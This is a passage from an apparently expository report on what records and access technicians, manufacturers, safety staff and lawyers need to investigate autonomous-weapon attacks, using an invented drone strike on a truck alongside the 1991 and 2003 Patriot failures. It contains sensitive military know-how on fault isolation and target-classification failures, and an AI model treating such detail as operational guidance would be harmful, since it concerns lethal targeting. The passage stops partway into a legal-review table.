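A force that cannot review every attack in depth can review a random sample, which works well for finding common problems but can easily miss rare ones. If a faulty update affects one attack in five, a sample of 50 will almost certainly include several examples. If 10 of 1,000 attacks went wrong, a sample of 50 has about a 60% chance of including none of them. If only one went wrong, the chance of missing it is 95%, even if it killed many people.

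Software can instead flag attacks that look unusual. It might select every attack that followed a warning or a lost link, used an out-of-date no-strike list, or had sensor scores that differed by more than 0.3. The attack on the truck would meet at least three of these conditions. A rule that flagged only scores within 0.05 of the threshold would miss it, because its score of 0.81 was 0.06 above the threshold of 0.75.

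Flagging cannot find mistakes that look normal in the data. If both sensors identify a truck as an armoured vehicle with a score of 0.95, and the lens is clear and the link is working, nothing in the data would cause the software to flag the attack. The software would also miss an error like the one at Minab if it checked only the weapon's log and not the age of the target data. Reports from the ground should therefore trigger a review even if the log looks perfect. If the flagging rules are too sensitive, they flag so many attacks that reviewers stop reading the records carefully.

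It makes sense to review both the attacks that the software flags and a random sample of the rest. Suppose the software flags 120 of 1,000 attacks. Reviewing those at 30 minutes each takes 60 hours, and reviewing a random 100 of the other 880 takes another 50. If the reviewers find no errors in those 100, they can say with 95% confidence that no more than about 25 of the 880 went wrong. That is still a lot of possible errors, and the commander should know the number before clearing the weapons to fly again.

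## Finding the fault and correcting the design: what technicians and manufacturers need

Before a commander can send a drone out again, a technician has to decide whether it is fit to fly. The technician has perhaps a few hours to examine that one drone, and the fault may have disappeared since it landed. The manufacturer has to decide whether the design is faulty, and can draw on data from every drone of that model.

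### Isolating the fault in one weapon

The drone that destroyed the truck came back, so the technician can examine it as well as its log. The technician should first copy the recorder's data and photograph the lens, because fog on the glass evaporates, and wiping it off destroys the best evidence of how thick it was.

Fault isolation starts with the configuration record. The technician compares the versions on the drone with the record and with the configuration that testers approved. A drone carrying last month's recognition model can malfunction even when every part works, and the technician could waste a day testing the camera. The check should include hardware, because a replacement camera from another supplier may produce images that differ slightly from those used to train the network.

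Technicians also need the results of the built-in test, in which the weapon checks its own parts at start-up and during flight. These tests are good at finding dead parts but often miss degraded ones. A camera with a fogged lens passes, for example, because its voltage is normal and it delivers all its images. The drone's fogging detector can catch this fault, but it makes errors too. Suppose lenses fog on 10% of flights, and the detector catches 90% of these cases but also gives a false warning on 5% of flights with a clear lens. Then 9% of all flights produce a true warning and 4.5% a false one, so one warning in three is false.

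The technician therefore compares the sensors' readings with one another and with earlier readings. The camera and radar scores for the truck differed by 0.39, but a single disagreement doesn't show which sensor was wrong. If the two differed by 0.08 on average before minute 12 and by 0.30 afterwards, something changed at about the time of the warning. The camera is more likely to be at fault if its images also lost contrast while the radar returns stayed as strong.

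Replay can narrow the search further. The path from lens to attack might have eight stages: lens, image sensor, cable, image processing, recognition network, combination rule, threshold and weapon command. Checking a value in the middle eliminates half the stages, so three checks can find a single fault among eight, but only if the log contains a value for each stage. For the truck, the technician can run the stored image through the same software on a ground computer. A result of 0.81 would rule out the drone's processor and leave either a bad image or software that worked as designed but still gave the wrong result. A result of 0.60 would point to the processor, its memory or an input that the log omitted.

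The technician should swap parts only after that, and only one at a time. If a new camera and a new cable go in together and the picture improves, nobody knows which old part was faulty, and a bad cable may end up back in the store. It helps to refit the old part afterwards, because if the fault doesn't return, the cause may have been a loose connector that the technician fixed by handling it. Some faults also appear only in certain conditions. A lens that fogged in cold, damp air will look clear in a heated tent.

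### The pattern each fault leaves

The table gives typical patterns. They are starting points for a technician, and two faults can occur together.

| Source of the fault | Typical pattern in the log | Check that helps to confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Readings drift or lose detail, and one sensor gradually parts from the others | Swap the sensor and view the same object |
| Wiring | Readings freeze, vanish or jump to impossible values for moments, often during turns or vibration | Move the cable while watching the signal |
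| Data | Sensors work normally, but a map or list conflicts with what they detect, and other weapons with the same file make the same error | Compare the file with headquarters' version |
| Software | Errors begin after an update, or grow with running time | Replay the inputs on the old and new versions |
| Behaviour policy | Inputs arrive correctly, and replay reproduces an action that nobody wanted | Send the case to the policy's author |
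| Human input | The weapon obeys a setting that differs from the written order | Compare the order with the entry and its time |

Suppose the camera with the fogged lens has a housing with a seal to keep out moisture and a heater to warm the glass. Fog on the inside of the glass suggests a leaking seal. If the log shows that the heater drew no current, the heater or its wiring has failed. If both parts work and other drones fogged in the same hour, the weather was too damp for the design. The technician then has nothing to replace, and the drone can fly only under a weather restriction.

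A new seal or heater would make this drone as good as the others, but every copy would still have the rule that gave priority to the camera's 0.81 over the radar's 0.42. The manufacturer will therefore need the technician to record the findings, the parts replaced and the test that the repaired drone passed, and to keep the old part with a reference to the flight's log.

### From one drone to the whole fleet

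A manufacturer compares copies to find out what the faulty ones have in common. Suppose the company has changed both the seal and the camera software during production, and armies report these numbers of fogging warnings on flights in damp weather:

| | Old seal | New seal |
|---|---|---|
| Old software | 4 in 200 flights (2%) | 31 in 210 flights (15%) |
| New software | 3 in 150 flights (2%) | 24 in 160 flights (15%) |

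The warnings correlate with the new seal, not the software, so the company can recall the drones with that seal and leave the rest in service. To draw this conclusion, it needed the logs of both the 62 flights with warnings and the 658 without, which a busy unit might be tempted to delete. The comparison could still mislead if most drones with the new seal went to the dampest valley, so engineers should compare both types at the same base on the same days.

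Repeated human mistakes can reveal a design fault too. A chapter on levels of autonomy in Williams and Scharre describes an Airbus A320 that flew into a hillside in January 1992. The crew thought they had selected a descent angle of 3.2 degrees but had commanded a descent of 3,200 feet per minute. Pilots had already reported at least six incidents on the same aircraft type in which someone entered a vertical speed instead of an angle. Each incident looked like pilot carelessness, but the seven cases together showed that the controls made the error easy to make, and the interface was later changed.

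### What the behaviour-policy author needs

The rule that takes the higher score worked as written, so no technician will find a broken part. Its author has to decide whether it was a bad rule. That person needs a detailed audit and a way to connect new sources of information to the policy as they appear, according to Keeley's chapter in Williams and Scharre. The fogging warning may be one such source.

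The author also needs records of encounters in which nothing went wrong. The table shows invented results from replaying four rules on 1,000 recorded encounters: 700 with civilian vehicles and a clear lens, 100 with civilian vehicles and a fogged lens, and 200 with armoured vehicles.

| Rule | Civilian vehicles attacked, clear lens | Civilian vehicles attacked, fogged lens | Armoured vehicles missed |
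|---|---|---|---|
| Higher score (current) | 4 of 700 | 9 of 100 | 10 of 200 |
| Average | 1 of 700 | 2 of 100 | 58 of 200 |
| Higher score, with the camera's score cut by 10% after a fogging warning | 4 of 700 | 5 of 100 | 13 of 200 |
| Higher score, but only the radar counts after a fogging warning | 4 of 700 | 1 of 100 | 21 of 200 |

The current rule does poorly in fog and reasonably well otherwise, which is much more useful to know than that one truck was lost. Averaging would avoid most of the wrongful attacks, but the drone would miss more than a quarter of the armoured vehicles. The 10% cut would have saved the truck in the incident, but that is a weak reason to choose it, because a truck with a camera score of 0.84 would still score 0.756 after the cut, above the threshold of 0.75. Relying on the radar spares four more civilian vehicles than the cut does but misses eight more armoured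 ones. Calculation can't determine how to weigh those numbers, so the army should make that choice and record who made it.

Such a table is only as accurate as the army's knowledge of what each vehicle was. Units tend to investigate the vehicles they attacked but not the rest, so they may never learn that a "truck" the drone did not attack was a rocket launcher. The table would then show too few missed targets for each rule.

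Because the author has a motive to defend the policy, somebody else should repeat the replay before the manufacturer declares the rule sound.

### The Patriot failure at Dhahran

In 1991 the US Army had data that revealed a design fault in its Patriot missile defense system two weeks before the fault contributed to the deaths of 28 American soldiers. The Patriot tracks aircraft and missiles by ground-based radar and fires interceptors at them. On 25 February, during the Gulf War, the Patriot battery protecting Dhahran air base in Saudi Arabia failed to track an Iraqi Scud missile, which hit the soldiers' barracks. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) reconstructs what went wrong.

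After detecting a possible Scud, the Patriot calculated where the missile should appear next and processed radar returns only from a window around that point, called the range gate. The calculation used the missile's speed and the time of the last detection. The computer's clock counted tenths of a second, and the software had to convert the count to seconds. One tenth has no exact form in binary, just as one third has none in decimals, and the computer's 24-bit registers cut it short. Skeel, in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile*, gives the stored value as 0.1 × (1 − 2<sup>−20</sup>). Converted times were therefore too small by about one part in a million:

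clock error = running time × 2<sup>−20</sup>

After 100 hours, or 360,000 seconds, this comes to 0.3433 seconds. The first three columns below come from GAO. The last column is extrapolated from an Israeli measurement of a 20% shift after eight hours.

| Hours running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the window (metres) | Shift as a share of the window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 | 2.5% |
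| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 | 20% |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 | 50% |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 | 120% |
| 72 | 0.2472 | 494 | 180% |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 | 250% |

When the radar's tracking window has shifted by 50%, the target lies at the edge of the window and the Patriot can no longer track it. The battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours. Its radar was searching in the wrong place, so the battery never engaged the Scud.

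Rounding alone does not explain this. As Skeel points out, tracking depends on the time between two radar pulses, and if both times are too small by the same proportion, the difference is almost exactly right. For two pulses one second apart after 100 hours, the computer gets 0.999999 seconds if it uses the old conversion for both. But programmers had added a more accurate conversion to help the Patriot handle fast ballistic missiles. The program needed it in about half a dozen places, and they did not insert it in all of them. When the software subtracted an old-style time from an accurate one, the errors no longer cancelled out, and it got 1.3433 seconds.

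Recorded data could have exposed the problem early, but the Patriot had no built-in recorder. Portable recorders were available, and US commanders chose not to use them because they believed the devices might shut the system down unexpectedly. Israeli commanders did use them, and on 11 February the Patriot project office in Alabama received their data, which showed the 20% shift after eight hours.

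The shift grows in proportion to running time, so a 20% shift after eight hours means 50% after 20. Army officials did not work this out from the Israeli data. They considered the Israeli experience unusual because they assumed that other users did not run their systems for eight hours or more at a time. Logs of running hours from the American batteries would have shown them at once that this assumption was wrong.

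The officials ordered a correction, and the project office released new software on 16 February. Five days later the office warned users that "very long run times" could shift the window, but didn't say how long was too long. Users could have removed the error by restarting the system every few hours, which took 60 to 90 seconds and set the clock back to zero. The new software reached Dhahran on 26 February, one day after the attack, because wartime transport took time to arrange.

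Better use of the data might not have saved the 28 soldiers. Skeel mentions serious doubts about whether Patriots could hit Scuds at all, so a battery that tracked this one might still have missed it. But the warning shows what a technician needs from a manufacturer: "restart every eight hours" would have been far more useful than an accurate description of the fault with no number in it. (The Patriots that shot down friendly aircraft in 2003 raise different questions, about attacks that should never have happened.)

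### Getting the correction to every weapon

Regression tests for a correction should include the conditions in which the old fault appeared. If engineers had tested the Patriot's more accurate conversion for only ten minutes after start-up, the window would have shifted by about one metre and the software would have passed. The Army later ran an endurance test to check for other problems caused by long running times. Engineers should also search the program for every place that uses the corrected calculation, since a test may not reach all of them. For the drone, they should check whether any other function, such as the one that tracks a moving vehicle, also takes the higher score.

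Until a correction arrives, the manufacturer and the army must choose between grounding the weapon, restricting it and accepting the risk. Suppose the correction takes ten days to reach the units, as the Patriot's did, and drones with fogged lenses encounter 100 civilian vehicles in that time. Under the current rule, they would attack about nine of them. Grounding every drone would prevent this but leave troops without support in clear weather, when the rule works reasonably well. Forbidding attacks after a fogging warning would prevent most of the harm while taking less support from troops, although the detector misses some fogged lenses. Keeley wants problems reported almost immediately, so that an army can quickly withdraw machines that share a fault.

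Afterwards somebody must prove that each weapon has the new version. A delivery list is not enough, because a file can reach a base and never reach the drone. A better method is for each drone at start-up to calculate a hash of the software it is running, sign the hash and send it to a central register. The register might show that 372 of 400 drones run the new version, 19 have received the file but not confirmed its installation, and 9 have not reported. The army should treat the other 28 as uncorrected and block their launch.

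The hash must come from the running software, because some computers return to an earlier version when a new one fails to start. Spare computers and maintenance laptops need checking too, because a technician who later replaces a damaged processor could easily reinstall the old rule from a forgotten copy.

Installing an update can also take a weapon out of service, which may tempt units to postpone it. The Army changed the Patriot's software six times during the conflict, and each installation shut the system down for at least one to two hours. The register should show any postponed updates and who approved the delay.

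### Who can read the logs

An army that owns a drone and has its log may still be unable to read the log. The file may be in a proprietary format that only the manufacturer's software can decode, or it may open easily but contain an unexplained entry such as "fault code 4417". Technicians need the decoder, a list of what the fault codes mean, and permission to use both. They need all three to work without a connection to the manufacturer.

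In the United States this depends on data rights, the licences that determine how the government may use and share a contractor's technical information. GAO's *Weapon System Sustainment* (2025) explains that the Pentagon generally gets unlimited rights to data about what it paid to develop, and narrower rights to data about what a company developed at its own expense. Whoever paid, the Pentagon has unlimited rights to data it needs for operation, maintenance, installation and training, unless that is "detailed manufacturing or process data". Officials and companies often disagree about this exception, and GAO has asked Congress to clarify it. A list of fault codes looks like maintenance data, but a company could argue that a recognition network's training records are process data, even though engineers may need them to explain why the network gave a truck a score of 0.81.

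Legal rights to data are also of little use if the data is missing or out of date. Staff on the F-35 fighter programme told GAO that the copies they receive are often old, so they depend on the contractor's systems for current information. The F/A-18 programme checks a 5% sample of each delivery and rejects 80% of deliveries because the contractor has put the wrong restrictions on them. The DOD Inspector General (2025), the Pentagon's internal watchdog, found that the Air Force could not be reasonably sure it had obtained the rights it intended to in the programmes under review.

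The delays can be long. Roll Call's *Contractor curbs on repair data causing Marines ‘significant’ issues* (2026) cites General Bradford Gering, the second-ranking Marine, as saying that repairing an amphibious vehicle's control panel through a contractor takes about eight months, whereas a trained Marine with an original part could do it in about four hours. Gering gave these figures to a senator campaigning for reform, so they may not be typical. A first-hand account published by the Atlantic Council describes units that have to diagnose faults over a hotline and then ship the equipment back to its maker. A fogged lens would dry in transit, before the maker could inspect it.

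### Repair rights in 2026

Reformers want a "right to repair" that would give the US military the data, tools and permission to repair its own equipment. Federal News Network's *HASC advances right to repair proposal, industry pushes back* (2026) reports that the House Armed Services Committee adopted a strong version in June, as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Under future contracts, the Pentagon would by default receive "government-purpose rights" to technical data, software and its documentation, which let the government share the material with other contractors for its own work but not for commercial use. A company that wanted tighter limits would have to list each item and show that it had paid for the development.

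The Senate committee approved its own bill with repair provisions by 18 votes to 9, according to Defense Daily's *SASC Approves $1.14 Trillion FY ‘27 NDAA With ‘Right to Repair’ Reform*. But Congress had removed similar language from the previous year's bill after heavy lobbying. Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform* reports that Mike Rogers, the House committee's chairman, doubted major reforms would survive as negotiators worked on the new bill's final text. Even if enacted, the House amendment would do little for weapons already under contract. It would help with logs mainly by covering the decoder and the documents that explain the format.

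Companies have serious objections. ITIF's *Defense Right-to-Repair Proposals Shouldn't Compromise IP, Innovation, or Safety* (2025), from a Washington think tank, argues that firms should keep ownership of what they developed with private money, especially since much of it also has commercial uses. Jovovic's *Decoding the Right-to-Repair Debate* (2026) lists lost revenue among industry's fears. Rogers warned that some firms would stop selling to the Pentagon and others would raise their prices. Representative Sara Jacobs, who supported the amendment, replied that GAO had looked for a case in which the government compromised a contractor's intellectual property and found none. Rowe and Kearby's *Trade Secrecy and the Government's Right To Repair* argues that existing trade-secret law already offers ways to disclose information under controlled conditions.

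Companies have a weaker case for keeping logs secret than for keeping manufacturing drawings secret. A rival cannot build the radar just from knowing that field 14 contains the radar score. A very large set of images and scores is more sensitive, because a rival could use it to train a network that imitates the original. That risk justifies limits on passing bulk data to competitors, but not on letting a technician read one drone's log.

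Manufacturers also fear that a readable log will become evidence against them. After a Boeing 757 crashed near Cali, Colombia, in 1995 because of a wrong waypoint entry, the airline went to court to shift part of the liability to the makers of the flight computer and its database software (Williams and Scharre describe the case). For commercial drones placed on the EU market from 9 December 2026, a navigation error by AI could make the manufacturer liable without proof of fault, according to Mondaq's *When Commercial Drones Go To Work*. Manufacturers may also worry about being blamed for someone else's bad repair. A maintenance log that identifies who changed which part, and when, protects them from such blame as much as it exposes their own carelessness.

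One compromise is pay-per-use access to a company's technical library, an idea that knowthetech's *Military Contractors Fight Right-to-Repair Mandate Over Data Access Concerns* attributes to industry groups. This could work at a depot but not on a front line where communications are jammed. The manufacturer would also learn which failures the army was investigating, possibly before the army had decided whether the manufacturer was at fault.

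Ukraine handles training data differently. Its Avenger Labs platform holds more than five million combat videos, and companies train their software on them inside an isolated computer system without viewing the footage directly. Access is free, but companies must license the resulting products to the Ukrainian military, according to Головне в Україні's *Україна відкрила союзникам унікальну базу з п’яти мільйонів бойових відео для навчання ШІ*, a summary of a New York Times article. In September 2026 Ukraine opened the platform to British companies (Livingstone (2026), in *Ukraine’s deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies*). An army could let manufacturers analyse mission logs in the same way, but it would have to let engineers view some of the footage, because they can't diagnose a fogged lens without seeing the picture.

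An army has the most bargaining power before it chooses a supplier. When the US Army bought a new gun system for its Stryker armoured vehicle, it gave better ratings to bidders who offered more data rights, and obtained a complete technical package. It had tried for years, without success, to buy unlimited data rights for the base vehicle. In 2024 it awarded that vehicle's manufacturer a five-year support contract without competition, for about $534 million, according to GAO.

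## Investigating an accident: what safety staff need

Safety staff investigate an accident to prevent the next one. Assigning blame is a separate task and can get in the way. A disciplinary inquiry into the destroyed truck might examine whether the operator was careless not to recall the drone, while safety staff would ask why protection against a fogged lens depended on an operator's attention. If the army only replaces the operator, the new one will have the same screen and instructions, and the accident could happen again.

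### The hazard log

Before the weapon enters service, safety staff start a hazard log, which lists each hazard, the safeguard meant to control it, and the evidence that the safeguard works. After an accident, they use the log to find out which safeguard failed, or whether the hazard had one at all. The table shows what part of the drone's hazard log might have looked like, using the invented test results from earlier sections.

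| Hazard | Safeguard | Evidence before service | What the record must show afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fogged lens makes a truck look armoured | The drone issues a warning and the operator recalls it | The detector catches 90% of fogged lenses, but nobody tested whether operators respond | When the warning reached the screen, and any reply |
| The policy trusts a fogged camera | The policy relies less on the camera after a warning | Failed: in 20 encounters the warning never changed the combined score | Both scores, and how the policy combined them |
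| The no-strike list is out of date | The drone refuses to launch with a list more than 12 hours old | Passed | The list's version and age |
| The link fails during a mission | None | None | Link status, and who accepted the risk |

The second row is the most troubling, because testers knew before the attack that the warning had no effect on the policy, and somebody still released the drone. The hazard log should name that person and give the date and reason for the release.

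The US military's standard for this work, MIL-STD-882E, dates from May 2012. The Pentagon amended it on 27 September 2023 (Change 1). DeLuca and Vega (2024), in *MIL-STD-882E*, report that a Pentagon working group found 62 gaps in the standard, and they describe a version F as a possible next step. Version E was still in use in 2026, when the Department of the Air Force referred to it in a safety rule dated 1 May (*DAFI91-202_AFMCSUP_AEDCSUP*, 2026).

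Under the standard, staff rate how severe and how probable each possible accident is, and an authorised person must accept the remaining risk before anyone is exposed to it. If a contract cites the standard without naming specific tasks, only the definitions and general requirements are mandatory, according to GlobalSpec's *MIL-STD-882E* (2023). A buyer who wants a detailed analysis of software hazards has to ask for it.

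The standard also ranks safeguards from strongest to weakest: removing the hazard through design, reducing it through design changes, adding safety devices, adding warnings, and relying on procedures and training. The drone's only protections against fog were a warning and an operator, the two weakest kinds.

It is less clear that the attack on the truck counts as an accident. Slides published by NDIA, an American defence industry association, quote the standard's definition of a hazard as a condition that could lead to "an unplanned event". That describes a warhead exploding in storage better than a drone carrying out an attack that its policy permits. Change 1 narrows this gap by adding a definition of civilian harm that covers deaths, injuries and damage from military operations, according to *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status* (Hales, 2023). It also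 lists civilian harm requirements among those that projects should identify and pass on to suppliers. The Pentagon plan behind the change called for safety reviews to consider features such as the ability to abort an attack after launch.

### Why the fogging warning did not stop the attack

For the warning to save the truck, the detector had to register the fog, the link had to carry the warning, and the operator had to see it, believe it and send a recall in time. Suppose the detector works in 90% of cases, the link in 80%, and operators respond correctly in 70%. The safeguard then works in about 50% of cases (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7). An onboard rule forbidding attacks after a fogging warning depends only on the detector, so it would work in 90%.

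Even the 70% may be too high, because if one fogging warning in three is false, operators who have recalled several drones with clear lenses may start to ignore the warnings. The chapter on levels of autonomy in Williams and Scharre lists ignored alarms and responses to false alarms among seven kinds of automation failure. It also states that designers of highly autonomous functions cannot count on human intervention to reduce the risk, so the machine has to meet the safety target by itself. On this view, the first row of the hazard log should not have passed a safety review, because the drone was allowed to attack without a link.

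Safety staff also need a record of safeguards that ran and found nothing wrong. If the log contains no entry from the no-strike check at minute 21, nobody can tell whether the truck passed the check or the check was switched off.

### The Dahlgren review of KEEL

When a safeguard is software, safety staff need to know that the code matches its author's design. In *Review of Knowledge Enhanced Electronic Logic (KEEL) Technology*, Mehmood and Sivapragasam (2016) tested whether the toolkit for KEEL, the graphical language that Keeley invented, turned two designs into correct Java code. They worked in a safety branch of the US Navy's weapons centre at Dahlgren, Virginia.

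One design was a thermostat that turns a furnace on when the temperature falls below 67 degrees Fahrenheit and off when it rises above 70. The reviewers tried a series of temperatures in the graphical design and then in the generated code, and got the same results. The other design used every function in KEEL. Compsim built a test program that fed identical inputs to this design and its code, and the outputs matched. The reviewers also read the code line by line and ran three analysis tools on it, and found no bugs. They concluded that nothing they had found would prevent the Navy from using KEEL.

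This evidence is useful but narrow. Mehmood and Sivapragasam did not examine the toolkit that generates the code, and they tested only one of its many output languages. They did the work under a joint research agreement with Compsim. They also told users to do a full safety analysis under MIL-STD-882E for any function that affects safety.

Matching code to a design does not show that the design is safe. If the thermostat's author had entered 27 and 30 degrees instead of 67 and 70, the code would have matched the design and the pipes would have frozen.

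The furnace in the review may be on or off at 68 degrees, depending on whether the temperature was last above 70 or below 67. A log of the current input is therefore not enough to explain the output, and the record must include the earlier state too. The standard C version of KEEL uses the same 381 lines of code for every design and stores the policy in tables of numbers. A safety office might approve the code once, but it has to check the tables every time the author changes them.

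### The Patriot losses of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three people. (The Patriot is the system whose clock error contributed to the deaths at Dhahran in 1991.) People ordered both launches, so these were not attacks by autonomous weapons, but those people relied on software that had classified the aircraft as missiles.

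The Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March. As it began to descend, a Patriot battery's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The battery's crew sent an electronic request for identification and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide whether to fire, and they fired. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the Royal Air Force inquiry, which found eight contributory factors, most of them safeguards that had failed or were missing.

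| Safeguard | What the inquiry found |
|---|---|
| Classification rules | They covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and were so broad that a descending Tornado met them |
| Encrypted identification signal | The battery's equipment worked, but the Tornado's had a fault that its crew did not know about |
| Unencrypted identification signal | The battery did not have the codes loaded |
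| Crew judgement | Training taught crews to react quickly and trust the system, and gave little attention to false alarms |
| Contact with headquarters | The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it relied on a radio relay through another battery |
| Flight routes | Planners had not taken the positions of the Patriots into account |

If the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

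The inquiry had the Tornado's data recorder, the wreckage, and statements from British and American witnesses, but it could not establish exactly why the identification equipment failed. A power failure was the most likely explanation, and investigators learned that the cockpit might not show some failures of this kind. Ground staff had tested the equipment before the engines started, but the inquiry found no firm evidence that it answered any request during the mission. A record of every request and reply would have shown when it stopped working. The senior officer who reviewed the inquiry recommended a check after take-off and a cockpit warning for every type of failure, both sensible whatever the exact cause.

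*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command's investigation found the battery's crew had fired in "perceived self-defense", within the rules and without negligence. That finding helps to settle whether the crew deserved punishment, and it is compatible with the British inquiry's finding that the rules themselves were part of the cause. Safety staff needed to look beyond whether the crew followed the rules, because leaving those rules unchanged would have put the next aircraft in the same danger.

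Eleven days later, a battery mistook the F/A-18 for an Iraqi missile and reported it to its command centre. The command centre and then a second battery made the same mistake. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports that each detection increased confidence in the others, and that the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles. Two batteries of the same type may share a flaw, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. If each misclassifies one aircraft in 1,000, both will be wrong about the same aircraft once in a million cases if their errors are unrelated, but once in 1,000 if a shared flaw causes all the errors. Investigators therefore need to know what each battery detected by itself and what information it had already received from others. The public summary, released 20 months after the attack, did not explain why the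 operators mistook a jet for a missile.

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, examined both losses and found three general shortfalls. The encrypted identification system performed very poorly, air defence systems shared too little information, and the Patriot's largely automatic operation did not suit airspace with many friendly aircraft. The board also said there was often too little data to determine the exact causes. Its full report is classified.

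Patriots engaged nine Iraqi missiles during the campaign. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), an Army study of how people and the system worked together, counts two friendly aircraft among 11 engagements by US units, or 18%. The error rate would look very low, about one in 20,000, if the two losses were instead divided by the 41,000 flights that coalition aircraft made. Testers would need about 60,000 independent trials without a failure to show with 95% confidence that an error rate is below one in 20,000.

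Still, discovering the problem did not take 60,000 trials. Hawley reports that operational tests had already revealed misclassifications, that software upgrades did not fully correct them, and that the information did not reach crew training. Exercises had also exposed the poor identification system. An Army briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) made the same point, and the Defense Science Board was puzzled that the fault had never attracted enough support for a lasting repair. A hazard log can keep a known fault open and assigned to a named person until the army corrects or formally accepts it, though it can't create support for a repair.

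The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control. Hawley adds that a crew is not in control if it accepts the software's recommendations uncritically. An operator with one minute to decide, no second source of information and no training in false alarms is a weak safeguard.

Friendly fire remains a problem in 2026. In March, Kuwaiti air defences shot down three US F-15E fighters (Britzky, Regan and colleagues, 2026, *Three US fighter jets accidentally shot down by Kuwaiti air defenses*). In December, a US pilot ejected from an F-16 because of what the military called "incorrect targeting" by another US aircraft (Slayton, 2026, *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’*). All seven people aboard the four aircraft survived, so investigators can ask them what happened.

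### Safety privilege

Witnesses are more likely to admit a mistake if the admission cannot end their careers. Some armed forces, including those of the United States, therefore protect certain safety evidence through "safety privilege". A safety board can promise witnesses that nobody will use their statements to punish them. The privilege also covers the board's analysis and recommendations. A separate legal inquiry collects its own evidence and interviews witnesses again without that promise. The Tornado case involved both a US Board of Officers and a US Safety Board, and the British inquiry recommended sending its full report to each.

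Suppose the person who wrote the drone's behaviour policy tells a safety board, "I chose the higher-score rule the night before a deadline and never thought about fog." The army now knows to check everything else this person wrote that month. Without the privilege, a lawyer would probably have advised the writer to say nothing. Supporters of the privilege believe such candour saves lives, but this is hard to prove because nobody can question the same witness both with and without protection.

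The truck driver's family would want to hear that admission too. The legal inquiry can ask the author the same question, but the author may answer, "I don't remember". The army would then know why the driver died, but the family and the court would not. An army could also abuse the privilege by recording embarrassing facts only in the protected report.

American courts have tried to separate factual findings from confidential material. In *Machin v. Zuckert* (1963), a federal appeals court protected confidential witness statements and the investigators' deliberations in an Air Force crash report, but not the factual findings of mechanics who had examined the wreckage. In *United States v. Weber Aircraft Corp.* (1984), the Supreme Court held that the public could not use the Freedom of Information Act to obtain such statements. International civil aviation rules are more flexible and let a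 state release protected records if the benefit outweighs the likely harm to future investigations. A similar rule would at least give the driver's family a way to argue for disclosure.

Recorder data usually counts as fact, so the safety and legal inquiries can both have it. For an autonomous weapon, this should include the event log, images, configuration record and hazard log, none of which depends on a promise to a witness. The same applies to a language model's written reasoning, because there is no witness whose career needs protecting. Recordings of operators' voices are harder to classify, and civil aviation protects cockpit voice recordings more strongly than other flight data. A safety board may keep the conclusions it draws from a replay confidential, but the legal inquiry must get the same inputs and software so that its own engineers can repeat the replay.

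A good record reduces the harm that the privilege does to victims. If the log shows that the policy did not respond to the fogging warning, the family can learn this without anyone's confession. But the author's reason for choosing the rule may exist only in a protected statement, unless the development records contain it.

### Recording attacks that did not happen

Safety staff can learn from near misses before anyone dies. According to a press account in the AI Incident Database, Patriot operators' screens in 2003 sometimes showed incoming missiles that did not exist. Other friendly aircraft may have briefly matched the rules for identifying a missile, then changed course before anyone fired. Records of such cases could have shown how often the rules failed.

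People tend to notice a near miss between two crewed aircraft because it frightens them, but nobody may ever know that a drone gave a civilian truck a score of 0.74 and flew on. The weapon should therefore flag scores close to the threshold and every attack that a safeguard blocked or a person cancelled. An attack on the wrong target that failed because the warhead did not explode is also a near miss.

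Near misses are valuable mainly because they are more common than accidents. Suppose a type of drone makes one wrongful attack in 500 missions and has one near miss in 50, and a new camera triples both rates. Over the next 100 missions there is still a 55% chance of no wrongful attack, so the army may notice nothing. But it should expect about six near misses instead of two. At the old rate, the chance of six or more would be under 2%.

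This works only if near misses and accidents have the same causes. A fall in the number of scores just below the threshold does not always mean the system has improved, because the trucks may now be scoring above the threshold. Safety staff can tell which has happened only if they know what the vehicles actually were.

Some near misses will never appear in a log. An operator may call back a drone because something about the picture looked wrong, and only the operator can explain what it was. Armies should make it easy for operators to report these incidents, protect them from punishment for honest mistakes, and tell them what changed as a result, because operators soon stop reporting problems if nobody seems to act on them.

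## Judging legality and assigning responsibility: what lawyers need

Lawyers need an autonomous weapon's records at two points. Before the weapon enters service, they have to decide whether an army can use it lawfully and under what limits. After an attack that may have been unlawful, they have to establish who did what and what each person knew. The same document may serve both purposes. A reviewer can rely on a test report to approve a weapon, and a court can later use that report to establish which faults the army already knew about.

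### What the weapons review asks

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I obliges a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". Some of the states that drafted the Protocol wanted an international body to conduct these reviews. The idea lacked support, so each state reviews its own weapons, according to *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities* from the Lieber Institute, a law-of-war centre at the US military academy. A state that buys a weapon cannot rely on the seller's review or another state's.

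Compliance is poor. More than 170 states have joined the Protocol, but fewer than 20 were known to conduct reviews, according to a 2019 estimate cited in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* (Buchan, 2026). The United States has not joined but has reviewed its weapons as a matter of policy since 1974.

American reviewers ask whether a weapon's design causes unnecessary suffering, whether the weapon is inherently indiscriminate, and whether it belongs to a prohibited category, according to the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge*. If the weapon passes, they consider what restrictions its use needs. The table applies these questions to the drone that destroyed the truck and adds a question about the drone's recorder.

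| What reviewers must decide | Evidence they need | What they would find for the drone |
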